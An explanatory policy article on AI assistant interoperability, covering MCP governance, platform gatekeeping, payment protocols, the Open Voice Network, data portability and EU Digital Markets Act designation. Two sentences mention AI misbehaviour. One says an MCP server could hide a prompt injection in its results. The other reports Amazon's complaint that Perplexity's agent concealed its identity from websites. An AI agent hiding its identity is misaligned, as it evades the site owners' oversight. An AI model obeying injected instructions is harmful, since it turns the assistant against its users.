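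In December 2025, Anthropic transferred MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new fund within the Linux Foundation. Anthropic, OpenAI and the payments company Block founded the fund, with backing from Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and others. A board drawn from the fund's members decides how to spend its money, while MCP's maintainers make the technical decisions. By the time of the transfer, ChatGPT, Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot all supported MCP, and Anthropic counted more than 10,000 public MCP servers.

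This arrangement makes it hard for Anthropic to withdraw MCP or change it to suit Claude. Anyone can use the published protocol, and a company that dislikes a new version can keep using the old one. But large AI companies employ many of the people who work on the protocol, and these companies choose which parts of it their own assistants support.

The protocol has already made it easier for developers to move plugins between assistants. OpenAI publishes instructions for converting a plugin made for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. It has also replaced one of its settings for displaying web pages inside plugins with a shared one, so developers have less to rewrite for each assistant. If OpenAI began charging a high commission, a property company could offer nearly the same plugin in Claude, but it would still lose access to people who only use ChatGPT.

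### Why a shared protocol does not guarantee access

A company that fully complies with MCP still needs OpenAI to approve its plugin before it can reach ChatGPT's users. Since September 2025, paying users have been able to get around this requirement by switching on a developer mode and connecting servers that OpenAI hasn't reviewed. But this resembles installing Android apps from outside the Play Store, which most people never do. Even an approved plugin may get little use if ChatGPT doesn't suggest it.

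The outside service has just as much power to refuse a connection. Amazon could run an MCP server and still choose which assistants to admit. WhatsApp could use MCP for its own assistant and no others. A company can also withdraw access later, as Google did when it stopped connecting Google Talk to outside servers after years of supporting the open standard XMPP.

Companies also exert control through accounts. An assistant can act for someone on a website only if the site issues it a key, which the site can cancel. Сизов (2026) reports in *Найновіші функції OpenAI спрямовані на модель магазину додатків* that OpenAI is offering its accounts as a login for other companies' apps. This saves users from creating another password, but a developer who relies on it could lose contact with customers if OpenAI closed their accounts or ended the arrangement.

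MCP also doesn't determine who takes the payment. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe have written the Agentic Commerce Protocol, an open standard for purchases through assistants. Any shop can support it, but OpenAI still decides which payment methods can appear inside ChatGPT. Plugins currently can't include anyone else's checkout.

The assistant's owner needs some of this control because anyone can write an MCP server, including one that hides a prompt injection in its results. Somebody has to check servers before millions of people connect them. But the owner doesn't have to be the only one checking, particularly when it sells a competing product.

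### The Open Voice Network

Companies had already tried to agree on common standards for an earlier generation of assistants. The Open Voice Network began in 2019, when apps written for Amazon's Alexa didn't work on Google's assistant or Siri. It joined the Linux Foundation, and its members included Microsoft, Deutsche Telekom and retailers such as Target, which didn't want to depend on Amazon's assistant to reach shoppers.

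The network proposed a registry that would work like the internet's domain name system. If someone asked any assistant for Target, the assistant would look up the name and connect the customer to Target's own service, instead of choosing a shop itself. The network also wrote specifications for passing a conversation from one assistant to another, and guidelines on privacy.

Amazon, Google and Apple controlled the leading voice assistants in the United States, and without them the registry gave access to few users. The network's technical work later moved to another part of the Linux Foundation, LF AI & Data, and became the Open Voice Interoperability Initiative. Its volunteers still publish specifications, now under the name Open Floor Protocol, but no leading assistant appears to have adopted them.

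MCP did better than the Open Voice Network mainly because it solved a problem for the assistants' owners. Claude and ChatGPT are more useful when they can read a company's files or search its products, and their owners didn't want to build every connection themselves. The Open Voice Network asked owners to give up their choice of which business a customer reached. MCP lets them keep that choice, which helps explain why it spread so quickly and why it has so little effect on which businesses assistants recommend.

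### Standards bodies and government incentives

*Aiming for AI Interoperability* (2025) proposes a larger role for standards bodies and governments. Faveri, Shank and colleagues wrote the report for CEIMIA, an AI research centre in Montreal, with money from Google's charitable arm. It covers technical connections between systems and consistency between countries' rules, and draws on earlier efforts in fields including telecommunications and the web.

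Their plan for standards bodies starts with better coordination and faster work on AI standards. Certification would then let companies show that they meet those standards, and more countries and groups would help write them. For governments, they propose early standards within 18 months, pilot projects by the end of the third year and cross-border connections by the end of the fifth. They note that governments can encourage companies through public purchasing, tax policy and research grants as well as legal duties.

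Public purchasing looks the most useful of these for AI assistants. A government that buys assistants for thousands of civil servants could require complete export of their data and support for open protocols, without having to prove that a supplier had broken competition law. But this wouldn't help consumers much unless the supplier offered them the same functions.

The timetable is slow for this market. The leading assistants adopted MCP within about a year of its release, and the largest AI companies launched competing personal agents within weeks of each other. Certification also helps outsiders only if an independent body runs it and platform owners accept the result; otherwise it becomes another approval that rivals have to obtain.

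Most of the early official work on agents concerns identity and security. The US standards agency, NIST, started an AI Agent Standards Initiative in early 2026 to support industry standards and open protocols, and to study how agents can prove their identity and what they are authorized to do. At the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains many of the web's standards, a community group is discussing how agents should find and communicate with each other. Community groups can publish proposals but not official W3C standards.

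A working group at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's basic protocols, is working on a way for automated visitors to identify themselves to websites. The visitor signs each request with a secret digital key, and the website checks the signature against a published key. OpenAI already uses such signatures for ChatGPT's agent. Signatures would address Amazon's complaint that Perplexity's agent concealed its identity, but they would also make agents easier to block. None of these bodies can order a company to admit an outside agent.

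### Moving chat history and memory

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all let users download their past conversations. ChatGPT's export includes them in two files, one for reading in a browser and one for processing with software. By spring 2026, Anthropic and Google had also added ways to import information from other assistants. Anthropic provides a prompt that users paste into their old assistant to get a list of what it remembers about them, which they then copy into Claude.

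A summary written by the old assistant works well for simple facts, such as a person's job, diet or preferred writing style. It is less reliable for everything else, because the assistant may omit or invent details. A full export avoids that problem, but the new assistant still has to work out which of several thousand conversations matter, and it may draw different conclusions from them than the old one did.

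An export also leaves out an agent's permissions to use other services, because each service has to issue a new key. Users may not fully control the memory even while they stay with a service. According to 송, people can't delete a Dot's memories one by one.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right to get a machine-readable copy of the personal data they have provided to a company, and to send it to another company. The first company has to transfer the data directly where this is technically feasible. The right covers data that people provide by using a service, so it should include the questions they type into an assistant. According to European regulators' guidance, it doesn't cover conclusions a company draws from the data. If an assistant infers that someone is anxious about money, that person can ask for a copy of the inference under a separate right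 of access, but the company doesn't have to supply it in a form a rival's software can use.

The Digital Markets Act requires the owners of designated services to give users continuous, real-time access to their data, free of charge, and to let them authorise another company to collect it. The European Commission hasn't designated ChatGPT, so this duty doesn't apply to it. If it did, a person could try Claude for a month while their ChatGPT memory stayed up to date in both.

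A legal right to the data would help most if companies agreed on what a memory file should contain. MCP could carry memories between assistants, but it doesn't specify what the file should contain, so each company would still decide how to organise the memories and which to release.

### Whether assistants count as gatekeepers in the EU

OpenAI is not a gatekeeper under the DMA, and the Commission has not designated any company's AI assistant. Google, Apple and Meta are gatekeepers for other services, so the Commission could order Google to open Android to rival assistants, but it can't use the same law to make OpenAI open ChatGPT to rival shops.

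The DMA has no separate category for AI chatbots, but ChatGPT may fit its existing category of virtual assistants. The law defines a virtual assistant as software that handles requests or questions and, based on them, gives access to other services or controls physical devices. In 2022 this meant products such as Siri and Alexa. A chatbot that only wrote essays would have been a doubtful case, but one that searches for flats through a plugin and buys furniture comes much closer to the definition.

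ChatGPT is also large enough in most respects. OpenAI reported that its search function alone had about 120 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September 2025, well above the 45 million threshold. Investors value the company at far more than the €75 billion threshold. It is less clear whether ChatGPT has the required 10,000 business users a year in the EU. The Business Hub, which OpenAI launched in November 2026, may help ChatGPT reach that number by letting verified companies manage profiles there with their products and prices.

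The Commission normally presumes that a company is a gatekeeper only after it has met the thresholds for three years, but it can act earlier after a market investigation. If a company seems likely to gain a lasting position soon, the Commission can apply only a few of the duties. These include letting users move their data and letting businesses offer lower prices elsewhere. The duty on prices could conflict with OpenAI's pricing rule for plugins.

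For now, this limited approach would suit ChatGPT better than full designation. Portability would help users leave without requiring a regulator to decide how ChatGPT should rank hotels or which plugins are safe. Full designation would ban OpenAI from favouring its own products in rankings, but compliance is hard to check when an assistant writes a different answer for each person. Designation could also burden OpenAI while it is still competing with Google and Meta, which own much of the distribution ChatGPT depends on.

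In 2025, the Commission asked companies and the public how the DMA should deal with AI, and the law's 2026 review considered AI. The review did not change the list of services the law covers. The Commission could designate ChatGPT as a virtual assistant without new legislation, but a separate category for AI services would need approval from the European Parliament and the member states.
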